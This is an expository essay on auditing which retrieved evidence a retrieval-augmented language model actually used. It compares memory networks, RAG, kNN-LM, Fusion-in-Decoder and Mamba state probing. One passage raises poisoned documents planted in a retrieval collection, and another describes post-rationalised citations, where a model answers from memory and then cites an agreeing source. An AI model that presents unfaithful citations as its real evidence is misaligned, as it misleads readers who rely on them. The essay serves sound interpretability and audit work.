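# Inspecting the evidence used by retrieval-augmented reasoning models

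## What does it mean to see which evidence a model used?

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that receives passages from an outside collection before or while it answers a question. The collection may be Wikipedia, a hospital's treatment guidelines or a law firm's files. On its own, a language model can use only what it learned in training, which may be outdated or wrong. Retrieval supplies newer material and gives the reader something to check, so many of these systems print citations next to their sentences.

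A reader who follows one of those citations and finds the fact in the passage will usually conclude that the model got the fact there. But agreement between the passage and the answer doesn't establish how the model reached the answer, because that process happens inside the model. People who build and audit these systems try to reconstruct it from a retrieval trace, the readable record of what the system fetched, attended to or cited while answering. How much a trace establishes depends on what "used" means, and the word covers several quite different facts.

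### From question to answer

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system has two parts. A retriever turns the question $x$ into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and compares it with a vector computed in advance for every passage $z$ in the collection. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), and an exponential turns the results into probabilities:

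$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z) \cdot q(x)\big)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the question's vector and $d(z)$ the passage's. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores. A generator, which is the language model proper, then reads the question and a passage joined into one text and writes the answer $y$. In one version of the design the generator scores the answer separately with each passage, and the system adds up the scores in proportion to the retrieval probabilities:

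$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

A simpler arrangement needs no joint training. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), an off-the-shelf search system finds relevant text in Wikipedia, and the model receives that text and the question as a single input.

In the sum above, each passage has its own term, so anyone can calculate what share of the answer's probability came through it. This isn't possible when several passages are combined in one input, because they no longer have separate terms. Even separate terms can mislead, because a generator that learned the answer in training will give that answer a high probability whichever passage it reads.

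### Where the information sits

A model's parametric memory is what it retains from training, stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Representing and Using Knowledge in NLP*, a Stanford lecture, Guu gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completing a sentence about the part of the intestine that Crohn's disease most often affects. GPT-2 wrote "the rectum", but the right answer is the ileum. The mistake is somewhere in the weights, but we can't look it up as an entry or trace it back to a document.

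An explicit store is a memory whose entries are separate, readable items, each with its own address. Memory networks, an older family of models, read sentences from such a store. Lewis and colleagues point out that their collection is raw text, so people can read it and also rewrite it to change the information available to the system.

In practice the two memories mix, sometimes within a single phrase. Lewis and colleagues had their model write a quiz clue for the answer "Hemingway". As it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the passage that mentions that novel had clearly the highest probability. After the first word of the title, the probabilities became roughly even across passages. The generator could finish the title from "The Sun" alone, without any retrieval. So the passage seems to have prompted the title and the weights to have completed it, and a single citation on the finished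 sentence would not show that both contributed. Guu notes that the mixture goes wrong when the model ignores the text it retrieved or relies on it too heavily.

Once a passage enters the network it stops being text. The network converts it into hidden states, vectors in which many pieces of information share the same numbers. The operation that moves information between these vectors is attention. For each item $i$ the network computes a score $s_i$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the items' vectors $v_i$ into one output $o$:

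$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

When three statements have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A person can read the three weights, but the next stage of the computation starts from the output, a single vector that mixes all three statements.

If the items are sentences in an explicit store, each attention weight applies to a sentence that a person can read. In a current language model, the items are word fragments (tokens), and the model repeats the attention operation in many layers, each with several attention "heads" running in parallel. A claim that such a model attended to a passage therefore has to specify the layer and head, and how the weights on the passage's tokens were added up.

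### Five claims about one statement

Take the question "Which country did the architect of the Sydney Opera House come from?" and suppose the retriever returns three statements:

- Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House.
- Jørn Utzon came from Denmark.
- The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973.

The model answers "Denmark". This is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it requires combining two or more statements. The statements are linked by Utzon, who is not named in the question. Such a link is usually called a bridge entity. Saying that the model "used" one of the statements could mean any of five things, and each needs a different kind of check.

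| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The retriever fetched the statement | The system's log |
| The model attended to it | The attention weights, at a stated layer and head |
| It supports the answer | A reading of the text, without any access to the model |
| The answer depended on it | A second run with the statement absent or altered |
| The model combined it with others in a particular way | Evidence about the intermediate steps, such as whether the computation went through Utzon |

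The sentence about 1973 shares its most distinctive words with the question, so a retriever is likely to fetch it. The model may then give it an attention weight close to zero, while a different model may give it the largest weight because of those same words. Even then, the sentence does not support the answer, because an opening date is irrelevant to where the architect came from.

The sentence about Denmark supports the answer once the design sentence has identified the architect. But Utzon is famous, and his nationality may well be stored in a large language model's weights. If so, the model would still answer "Denmark" with the sentence about Denmark removed from the input, so its answer does not depend on that sentence.

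If a model has no knowledge of Utzon in its parametric memory, and removing either the design sentence or the Denmark sentence makes its answer wrong, then the answer depends on both sentences. This doesn't show that the model went from the building to its architect and then to his country. A much cruder rule would pass the same test: find the person whose name occurs in two statements, and report the country next to that name. That rule needs both sentences but doesn't depend on the word "designed". If we change "designed" to "photographed", the rule still returns Denmark, although nothing in the input now identifies the architect.

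A claim in the table can also be true when the one above it is false. A document in some library can support the answer even if the retriever never fetched it. An answer can also depend on a statement that does not support it. For example, a stray sentence about Copenhagen's parks might make an uncertain model more likely to answer "Denmark" while giving a reader no reason to believe that answer.

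### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers had already met a version of this problem in work on explaining model predictions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

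Asking people to rate explanations does not help establish whether an explanation matches the model's process, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct outputs, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decided. Similarly, a retrieval trace full of passages that agree with the answer can please readers even if the model did not use those passages.

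Two more of Jacovi and Goldberg's points apply directly to attention over a store. Some designers call a model "inherently interpretable" because its structure seems to expose its reasoning, and attention has often been seen this way. Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim to test by the same standards as any other explanation. They also point out that every explanation that scores each part of the input assumes the parts contribute independently, though they don't endorse this assumption. It fails for the Opera House question, because a model with no memory of Utzon can use the Denmark sentence only if the design sentence identifies him. A separate score for each sentence cannot express that dependence.

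They do not expect anyone to find a perfectly faithful explanation, because every explanation loses something by simplifying. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied the distinction to citations. A citation of document $a$ for a generated statement $s$ is correct if $a$ supports $s$. It is faithful if, in addition, the model retrieved $a$ and $a$ had a causal effect on $s$. A reader can check the support by reading the document, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the document had a causal effect.

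Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany when given two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising its night-life. The model may cite the capital document because it took the answer from there. It may also answer from parametric memory and then cite the capital document because it agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. Or it may answer from memory and cite the night-life document merely because it contains the word "Berlin". An attentive reader will catch the night-life citation, but the first two cases produce the same answer and citation, so the reader can't tell them apart.

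Some papers use "answer faithfulness" for what Wallat and colleagues call correctness, so a published faithfulness score may measure only whether the evidence supports the answer.

Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and they add conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it differently, from other evidence or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. The first condition is hard to check from outside because it allows the statement to stay the same. A model that reads a fact in a passage, then falls back on memory when the passage changes, gives the same answer both times, and so does a model that never used the passage.

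Researchers disagree about how to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) argues that input and output alone cannot reveal faithfulness, so one has to look at the model's internal computation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) instead uses a behavioural rule that counts a claim as coming from memory if the model repeats the same value after someone has edited the passages to assert a different one. The positions are closer than they sound, because a single answer is compatible with either origin and comparing the answers from before and after the edit excludes only some possibilities. If the model could have used either the passages or its memory in the first run, the comparison cannot show which one it used.

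### Corroborative and contributive attribution

"Attribution" has the same double meaning across machine learning. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the two meanings corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support an output. Each source either supports the output or doesn't, and "support" can mean that the source contains the same words, that it contains a valid paraphrase, or that the output follows from it. The same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

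Contributive attribution scores how important a source was to a particular model's output, from 0 to 1, by comparing that model with a counterfactual model that never had the source. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source would change the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed. If removing it would change the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute under a test that compares meanings, because only the units changed.

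Strictly, they define contributive attribution for training data, so their counterfactual is a model retrained without the source. In an appendix, they also treat text in the prompt as a domain, and Abbas and colleagues adopt both terms for retrieved passages. For passages, the counterfactual takes far less compute, because the same model can run again without the passage. In these terms, a faithful citation names a retrieved passage that both corroborates the claim and contributed to it.

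### Who needs the difference

Many people don't need to know which evidence a model used. For example, a fact-checker may only want to know whether a sentence is true. If the collection is trustworthy, a passage that states the same thing is enough, whether or not the model used it.

Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Abbas and colleagues would say that such a document lacks confirmatory power. That seems too strong, because a sound guideline confirms a true statement however the model produced it. But a clinician using the system can't be sure that the answer depends on the guideline. If the hospital revises the guideline, a model that answers from its training may keep giving the old advice.

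In legal drafting, the two kinds of attribution address different concerns. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to write a rental contract. Corroborative sources let the lawyer check the clauses against local law. Contributive sources would show if the wording came from contracts written for another state or country.

An auditor may suspect that someone has planted a poisoned document in the collection, one written or altered to change the system's answers. The auditor then needs to know whether that document influenced the answer. Citations can't establish this, since the model may have taken the false claim from the planted document and cited a harmless one. Evidence of influence alone is not enough either. Worledge and colleagues, writing about poisoned training data, class its detection among the tasks that need both kinds of attribution, because a source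 can influence an output without any connection in meaning, and removing such a source may leave the false claim in place.

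## What does attention over a store of statements show?

A system would be easiest to audit if it kept its evidence as separate sentences, read from them in a few distinct rounds, and produced a number for every sentence in every round. Memory networks come close to this. Researchers at Facebook AI Research built them in 2014 and 2015 and tested them mostly on tiny stories in which a person can work out every answer by hand.

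### One statement at a time

In *Memory Networks*, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) wanted to fix a weakness of recurrent networks, the usual language models of the time. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and compresses what it has read into a hidden state, so it tends to lose facts from early in the text. Their model instead stores each sentence verbatim in the next free slot of a memory. In one of their stories, which has six short sentences, Joe and Fred each go to the kitchen, where Joe picks up the milk. Joe then travels to the office, leaves the milk there and goes to the bathroom.

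The question is "Where is the milk now?" The model computes a score $s$ for how well the question $x$ matches each sentence $m_i$, and picks the sentence with the highest score:

$$o_1 = \arg\max_i \; s(x, m_i)$$

Here that is "Joe left the milk". The model then searches again, this time matching each sentence against the question and the first pick together:

$$o_2 = \arg\max_i \; s([x, m_{o_1}], m_i)$$

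The second pick is "Joe travelled to the office". Each reading of the store is called a hop, and its result shapes the next hop. A separate component then scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and the two picks, and outputs "office".

The two picked sentences are a strong kind of trace because the component that chooses the answer word receives only them and the question. Any other sentence can affect the answer only by competing for a pick. If the model takes the highest score, deleting a sentence that wasn't picked doesn't change the answer. The reason for the second pick is also partly open to inspection. Because the model treats text as an unordered collection of words, a sentence's score for the second pick is the sum of its match with the question and its match with the first pick.

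Taking the highest score works badly on stories, however, because the model may pick a room that Joe has since left. Weston and colleagues had the model go through the sentences in order, keeping a current winner and comparing it with the next sentence, with a learned adjustment for which of the two is older. With this method, a losing sentence can affect which one the model picks. Suppose three sentences have matching scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, in that order, and the later sentence in each comparison gets a bonus of 0.5 (all invented numbers). The second beats the first by 1.1 to 1.0, and the third beats the second by 0.7 to 0.6, so the model picks the third. Without the second sentence, the first would beat the third by 1.0 to 0.7. The outcome therefore depended on the second sentence, even though it isn't in the list of picks.

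The model learned which sentences to pick from training labels that marked each supporting sentence. Training pushed the labelled sentence's score above the others by a set margin. A simulator with four characters, three objects and five rooms generated the stories and questions, so nobody had to label sentences by hand. On the hardest set, where the sentence that settles the answer could lie up to 65 sentences back, the model answered 99.9% of questions correctly with two picks and 44.4% with one. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a more elaborate internal memory, answered 29.0% correctly. Weston and colleagues attribute their model's mistakes to picking the wrong statement, which a person can see in the trace.

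These stories also avoid the problem that made the Opera House question hard to interpret. A model may have learned in training that Utzon was Danish, but it can't have learned where Joe left the milk, because that changes from story to story. Another test used a story with names and places that had never appeared in the model's training data, such as Bilbo, Gollum and Mount-Doom. The model correctly answered that the ring was at Mount-Doom, a word it can only have taken from the story.

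When a store is so large that the model scores only some of its statements, readers can't tell from the picks alone whether a missing statement scored badly or was never scored. Weston and colleagues also ran the single-pick model on 14 million statements mined from the web, which were too many to score quickly, so they tried two shortcuts. Scoring only statements that share a word with the question cut the candidates to about 13,000, but F1, a measure of answer quality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.68. Grouping words with similar meanings left about 177,000 candidates and gave an F1 of 0.80.

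### From picking to weighting

Few real question collections label the supporting sentences. Without labels, the 2014 model is hard to train because it picks the sentence with the highest score, and slightly raising another sentence's score doesn't affect the answer until that score becomes the highest. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) replaced this choice with attention weights, which change smoothly with the scores. Their model can therefore learn where to read when trained only on questions and answers.

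The model first turns the question into a vector $u$. Each sentence gets two vectors. The first, $m_i$, serves for matching, and the second, $c_i$, holds the content that the model will pass on. The score of sentence $i$ is the dot product of the question vector with the matching vector, and softmax is the usual name for the step that converts scores into attention weights:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m_i)$$

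The weights then mix the content vectors:

$$o = \sum_i p_i\, c_i$$

To start another hop, it adds the result to the vector it used for the search. With $k$ as the number of the hop:

$$u^{k+1} = u^k + o^k$$

After the last hop, $K$, a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary word turns the total into a probability for each word, and the most probable word is the answer:

$$\hat{a} = \text{softmax}\big(W(u^K + o^K)\big)$$

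One story in the paper has four sentences and the question "Where is the apple?" The table shows a two-hop calculation for this story. The scores are invented to show the arithmetic, and the weights are calculated from them.

| Sentence | Score, hop 1 | Weight, hop 1 | Score, hop 2 | Weight, hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam walks into the kitchen. | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Sam picks up an apple. | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.04 |
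| Sam walks into the bedroom. | 0 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Sam drops the apple. | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.04 |

In the first hop, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.7, 1 and 20.1, which add up to 24.8, so the last sentence gets a weight of 20.1/24.8 = 0.81. The search vector for the second hop then contains the question plus a mixture that is mostly "Sam drops the apple". The model adds a vector for each sentence's distance from the question, so the search vector also encodes when Sam dropped the apple. The second hop can therefore favour the last place Sam entered before the drop. The kitchen sentence also gets a little weight because it describes Sam entering a room, but the model answers "bedroom".

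The weights alone do not give the size of each sentence's contribution to that answer. Because the model only adds vectors between hops, the score of any word $w$ before the final softmax splits exactly into parts:

$$W_w \cdot u^1 \;+\; \sum_i p_i^1\,(W_w \cdot c_i^1) \;+\; \sum_i p_i^2\,(W_w \cdot c_i^2)$$

Each sentence's contribution to a word's score is its weight multiplied by how strongly its content vector favours that word. "Sam drops the apple" has a weight of 0.81 in the first hop but names no room, so it may add almost nothing to the score of "bedroom". It matters because it directs the second hop to the right sentence. The sum of contributions doesn't show this influence, which passes through $u$, the vector in which the model merges the question with what it has read.

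### Error rates with one, two and three hops

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the model on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simulated question with a total vocabulary of 177 words. The questions range from counting objects to finding a route between rooms. With 1,000 training problems for each kind, their best version had a mean error of 12.4% (the paper's text gives 12.6%, but the results for the 20 tasks average 12.4%). The earlier model, trained with labels for the supporting sentences, had a mean error of 6.7%, and an LSTM had 51.3%. With 10,000 problems for each kind, the gap narrowed, with errors of 3.2% with labels and 4.2% without.

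They also tried replacing the labels with a rule based on shared words. A sentence counted as a valid first pick if it shared a word with the question, and as a valid second pick if it shared a word with both the first pick and the answer. The mean error with this rule was 40.2%, far higher than for a model that learns its own matching from the answers.

Changing the number of hops gives the clearest evidence that successive readings matter. The table shows error rates for versions trained on all 20 tasks together, with 1,000 problems per task.

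| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting statement | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Two supporting statements | 62.0% | 15.6% | 14.0% | 80.0% |
| Three supporting statements | 76.9% | 31.6% | 33.1% | 80.0% |
| Basic induction | 47.4% | 51.3% | 3.5% | 77.0% |

The model can attend to the same sentences whatever the number of hops. With a single hop, the weights depend only on the question, and nothing in "Where is the milk?" favors "John moved to the hallway" over any other sentence about a room. A second hop can use the name of whoever last had the milk. The drop from 62.0% to 15.6% therefore suggests that the first reading directs the second.

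The number of hops does not correspond to the number of reasoning steps. The third hop brought no improvement on questions with three supporting statements, but it produced almost all of the improvement on the induction task. In a typical induction story, Greg is a frog, Brian is a frog and Brian is yellow, so the expected answer to "What colour is Greg?" is yellow.

### Where the weights fell

Sukhbaatar and colleagues print the attention weights for one story from each of the 20 tasks, next to the simulator's labels for the supporting sentences. They conclude that on most tasks the model learned to focus on the supporting sentences without being given the labels.

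In the story about Greg, for example, the first hop puts a weight of 0.76 on "Greg is a frog", the second puts 0.98 on "Brian is a frog", and the third puts 1.00 on "Brian is yellow". A person would probably reason in the same order, and the model gives the right answer. In the story about the milk, the first two hops both put the most weight on "John took the milk there" (0.88 and 1.00), and the third puts 1.00 on "John moved to the hallway". The model is right again, but it used two of its three hops on the same sentence.

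The model answered 18 of the 20 printed questions correctly, and its two mistakes are of different kinds. In one, the model had to give the route from the kitchen to the bedroom. The correct answer is south and then west, which follows from "The garden is south of the kitchen" and "The garden is east of the bedroom". The model put a weight of 1.00 on "The hallway is north of the kitchen" in all three hops and answered "north, north". The trace is useful here because it shows that the model gave no visible weight to either of the sentences it needed. The version in the figure got 66.5% of such questions wrong.

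The other mistake concerns a story with two sentences, "The red square is below the red sphere" and "The red sphere is below the triangle". Asked whether the triangle is above the red square, the model incorrectly answers no. Both sentences are needed to answer the question, and all the attention weight falls on them because the story has no others. Checking only which sentences the model attended to would therefore not reveal the mistake.

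A correct answer can also draw on sentences that do not support it. In one story, the question is what Gertrude is afraid of. The first hop puts a weight of 0.99 on the sentence that Gertrude is a cat, and the second puts the same weight on the sentence that cats are afraid of wolves. In the third hop, the weight on the sentence about cats drops to 0.62, while "Sheep are afraid of wolves" gets 0.31 and "Mice are afraid of wolves" gets 0.07. The sentences about sheep and mice are not evidence of what a cat fears, but they also contain the word "wolves", so they may have raised the score of the right answer.

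The printed weights are sometimes incomplete. In a story about the sizes of boxes and suitcases, the printed first-hop weights add up to only 0.21, although the weights in each hop must add up to 1. The figure leaves out the entries that received the remaining 0.79. These may be other sentences, or the empty slots that fill up the memory when a story is short. The printed weights for the third hop in a yes-or-no story also add up to less than 1.

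The figure is limited evidence because it shows only one story per task, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues do not report how often the weights match the labels over the whole test set. The labels mark the sentences that a reader needs to deduce the answer, not the sentences the model used, so a match shows that the model put its weight where a reader would look. To find out whether the answer depended on a sentence, they would have had to remove or change it and run the model again. Later researchers disputed at length whether attention weights can ever replace that test.

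A readable store does not by itself produce a sensible attention trace, since the results also varied with the random initialization and the training schedule. On some tasks the model sometimes failed badly, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. They don't compare attention weights across runs, so it's unclear whether two runs that answer equally well attend to the same sentences. On the induction task with 1,000 problems, error fell from 52.1% to 1.6% when they trained the network without the attention softmax at first and restored it later.

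Sukhbaatar and colleagues also built a larger version, with longer vectors and the same matrices in every hop, that sets negative numbers in the vector $u$ to zero after each hop. On the two tasks on which the printed stories fail, its error was 2.3% instead of 66.5% for path finding and 18.6% instead of 40.7% for positional questions. They describe setting negative numbers to zero as crucial, but this step makes the model harder to inspect. The answer's score no longer splits into one part per sentence, because whether a number is set to zero depends on everything the model has added so far.

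### How much text one entry holds

A person inspecting a store reads sentences, but the model computes with vectors made from them, which may contain less information. In the simplest version of the 2015 model, a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, so "The garden is north of the kitchen" and "The kitchen is north of the garden" have the same vector, apart from the part that marks their place in the story. On the bAbI task with statements like these, this version got 32.0% of questions wrong. Also encoding word order in the vectors reduced the error to 3.8%. A weight of 1.00 on the garden sentence would look the same in both versions, but only the second version's vector would encode which place is further north.

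Entries can also be too small to count as evidence. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the same design to predict the next word in a text, storing one word in each slot. They averaged the weights over the test set and found that some hops concentrated on the most recent words while others spread over the whole memory. These averages indicate how far back the model attends, but few people could judge a prediction from a list of weighted single words.

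*The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) compared entries of different sizes on text written by people. Each passage had 21 sentences from a children's book, with one word removed from the last sentence. Given the first 20 sentences, the model chose the missing word from ten candidates. The entries were single words, whole sentences, or short windows of text centred on each mention of a candidate. Entries larger than a word but smaller than a sentence gave the best results, though the best size depended on the kind of word missing. Several hops helped only when the entries were single words.

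For the windows, Hill and colleagues therefore built a one-hop version in which the attention weights directly determine the answer. A candidate's score is the sum of the weights on all the windows around its mentions. The trace is complete in this respect, since anyone can add up the weights and arrive at the model's choice.

It is hard to say what those weights measure. Hill and colleagues had no labels for the supporting windows, so during training they assumed that the right one was among the windows centred on the correct answer. Where there were several, training used the one the model already scored highest. But a window can contain the answer without supporting it, just as the document about Berlin's night-life contained the word "Berlin".

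In one of their examples, a Mr. Baxter warns Esther, a new teacher, that the older boys in her school will give her trouble and that a Mr. Cropper will secretly back them. The name missing from the last sentence, "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little", is Baxter. The 20 sentences mention Baxter once and Cropper four times. If the Baxter window had a weight of 0.35 and each Cropper window 0.15 (invented numbers), Baxter would have the highest single weight, but the model would choose Cropper because Cropper's four windows total 0.60.

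Even if the model chose Baxter, the weights would give a reader little reason to agree. A five-word window around his name contains little more than "Mr. Baxter privately had". The evidence that he might have exaggerated is in the sentence where he warns Esther that she will have her hands full. That sentence mentions none of the ten candidates, so it has no window and can't receive any weight.

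## What becomes harder to see when retrieved text passes into hidden states?

A person inspecting a memory network can list the sentences available to it, delete one without changing the stored vectors of the others and, in the simplest version, calculate exactly how much each sentence contributed to the answer's score. Few later designs allow all of this, because they mix information from different sentences, usually to make the model more accurate or efficient. Designs differ in when they do this, and the earlier the mixing happens, the less a person can separate the sentences' contributions afterwards.

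### All statements in one state

Recurrent networks mix statements as they read them. Their current counterparts are state-space models, which also read a text token by token into a state of fixed size. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, examined two models from Mamba, a leading family of this kind. In each layer, the state $h$ changes when the model reads token $t$:

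$$h_t = \bar{A}_t\, h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's vector, $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, and $\bar{B}_t$ sets how strongly the new token enters it. Both depend on a selection gate, which the layer computes from $x_t$. A high gate value nearly erases the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a low value leaves the old state almost unchanged.

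As an invented example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0 and is halved before each statement adds to it. Three statements that add 2, 3 and 1 would take it to 2, then 4, then 3. Statements that add 4, 2 and 1 would also leave it at 3, so one can't tell from the final state what was added. A real state is much larger, with about a million numbers in each of 56 layers in the larger of the two Mamba models. But its size stays the same however long the text is, and no group of numbers belongs to a particular statement. To delete a statement, one has to rerun the model on the text without it.

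Researchers usually examine such a state by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from it. Yarden and colleagues gave models a name, then a long list of people, each with one of 20 professions, and asked for the named person's profession. After the model had read past the right entry, they saved the state and trained a probe for each layer to predict the profession from it. When they put the word "target" in front of the right entry, the probes succeeded in earlier layers and more reliably. In a version of the task with phone numbers, adding the same word more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

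A probe can't list what a state contains, because somebody has to decide in advance what to look for and supply labelled examples. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Yarden and colleagues therefore treat their probe results as correlations, and their experiments include a case where the model had information that it failed to use. They trained probes to predict, from the vector of each phone number's last digit, whether the number belonged to the named person. In some of the layers that matter most for retrieval, the probes did this perfectly, but the gates, which the model computes from those same vectors, did not yet adequately reflect the information.

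To find out what the gates do, they used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. They took the gate values for the ten digits of the right phone number from a run with the word "target" and put them into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked lists, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of the unmarked ones, so the gates on those ten tokens affect the answer. Each token has its own gate values, one for each head in each layer, which comes to 7,168 per token in the larger model. These values measure how strongly a layer wrote the token into its state but not whether a later step read it, so they would be an incomplete trace of the evidence the model used.

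### Exact shares of an answer

The original retrieval-augmented design keeps documents apart for much longer. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the generator reads one document per run, and Bayes' rule turns the separate terms into shares of the answer's probability:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z')}$$

Take two documents with invented probabilities:

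| Document | Retrieval probability | Answer's probability with this document | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

The products add up to 0.38, the answer's total probability. A log of the search would show document A ranked first, but B supplied 84% of the answer's probability. A document's share of this probability also doesn't measure its effect on it. A's share is positive, but deleting A and giving B all the retrieval probability would raise the answer's probability from 0.38 to 0.8.

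The calculation also doesn't show what happens inside the generator, a network with 400 million parameters that may have learned the answer in training. If the generator gives the answer a probability of 0.8 with either document, the shares become 0.6 and 0.4, which are just the retriever's own probabilities for the two documents. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Some of those documents may have held useful clues, but where the answer came from parametric memory, the formula still credits the documents because it has no term for that memory.

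Training also makes the retrieval probabilities harder to interpret. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever without labels for the right documents, by rewarding the whole system for correct outputs. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021), which uses the same design, explains that the retriever learns to give more weight to passages that help produce the correct tokens. A high retrieval probability may therefore reflect what helped this generator during training as well as how well the passage fits the question.

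Keeping the documents apart makes it harder to combine facts from them. If one document says who designed the Sydney Opera House and another gives Utzon's nationality, neither run of the generator includes both facts. A generator that hasn't already learned about Utzon will give "Denmark" a low probability in each run, and adding the two probabilities doesn't combine the facts. Lewis and colleagues' other version adds up the documents' contributions separately for each word, so one output can draw on several documents. But each run still reads only one document and the words written so far, so one document can affect a run on another only through those words.

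### A store of word occurrences

Exact credit is also possible with a much larger store. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model over a text collection. For every word in it, they saved the word together with the model's hidden state just before that word. A store made from one set of Wikipedia articles had 103 million entries. To predict the next word of a new text, their system, kNN-LM, finds the 1,024 entries whose saved vectors are closest to the current hidden state and gives closer entries more weight. The weights of all entries that hold the same word add up to that word's probability, $p_{\text{kNN}}$. The system then mixes this with the language model's ordinary prediction, $p_{\text{LM}}$:

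$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

A $\lambda$ of 0.25 worked best on the Wikipedia text, and 0.65 worked best when the model had to adapt to a different kind of text. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, the store gives "Denmark" a probability of 0.8, and the language model alone gives it 0.2. The combined probability is (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.2) = 0.35, and the store supplied 0.2 of that, or 57%. This share can be divided among individual entries in the store, each of which can be traced to a place in a text.

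This formula has a separate term for parametric memory, but the separation is incomplete because Khandelwal and colleagues built their first stores from the same text that had trained the language model. Deleting an entry from such a store doesn't delete what the weights learned from that passage.

Readers also can't easily tell why an entry matched. In the Wikipedia experiments, each saved vector is a hidden state computed from at least 1,536 preceding tokens, and a short distance between two vectors doesn't show what their contexts have in common. The matched entry also may not support the prediction, because it records only that a word once followed a context with a similar hidden state.

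*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that a standard language model also predicts the next word by comparing its current hidden state with a set of vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary. But training shaped each vector on every text in which the word could have appeared, so no vector can be traced to a particular source.

### Passages that meet only in the decoder

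Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, wanted a model that could combine evidence from many passages. Their design, Fusion-in-Decoder, splits the work between an encoder $E$, which turns text into hidden states, and a decoder $D$, which writes the answer. The encoder reads the question with one passage at a time. The decoder then attends over the hidden states of all the passages together:

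$$a = D\big([E(\tilde{p}_1);\, \dots;\, E(\tilde{p}_n)]\big)$$

Here $\tilde{p}_i$ is the question joined to passage $i$. The encoder's output for a passage contains nothing from the other passages, so attention to those hidden states can at least be attributed to that passage. One can also delete a passage's hidden states and rerun the decoder while the rest stay exactly the same. However, the output probability is no longer a sum with one term per document. The decoder mixes the passages over several layers and produces a single probability for each word, and no formula divides this probability among the passages.

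Encoding passages separately also saves computation. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens. When these are encoded separately, each encoder layer compares at most 6.25 million pairs of tokens, against 625 million if all 25,000 tokens were encoded as one text.

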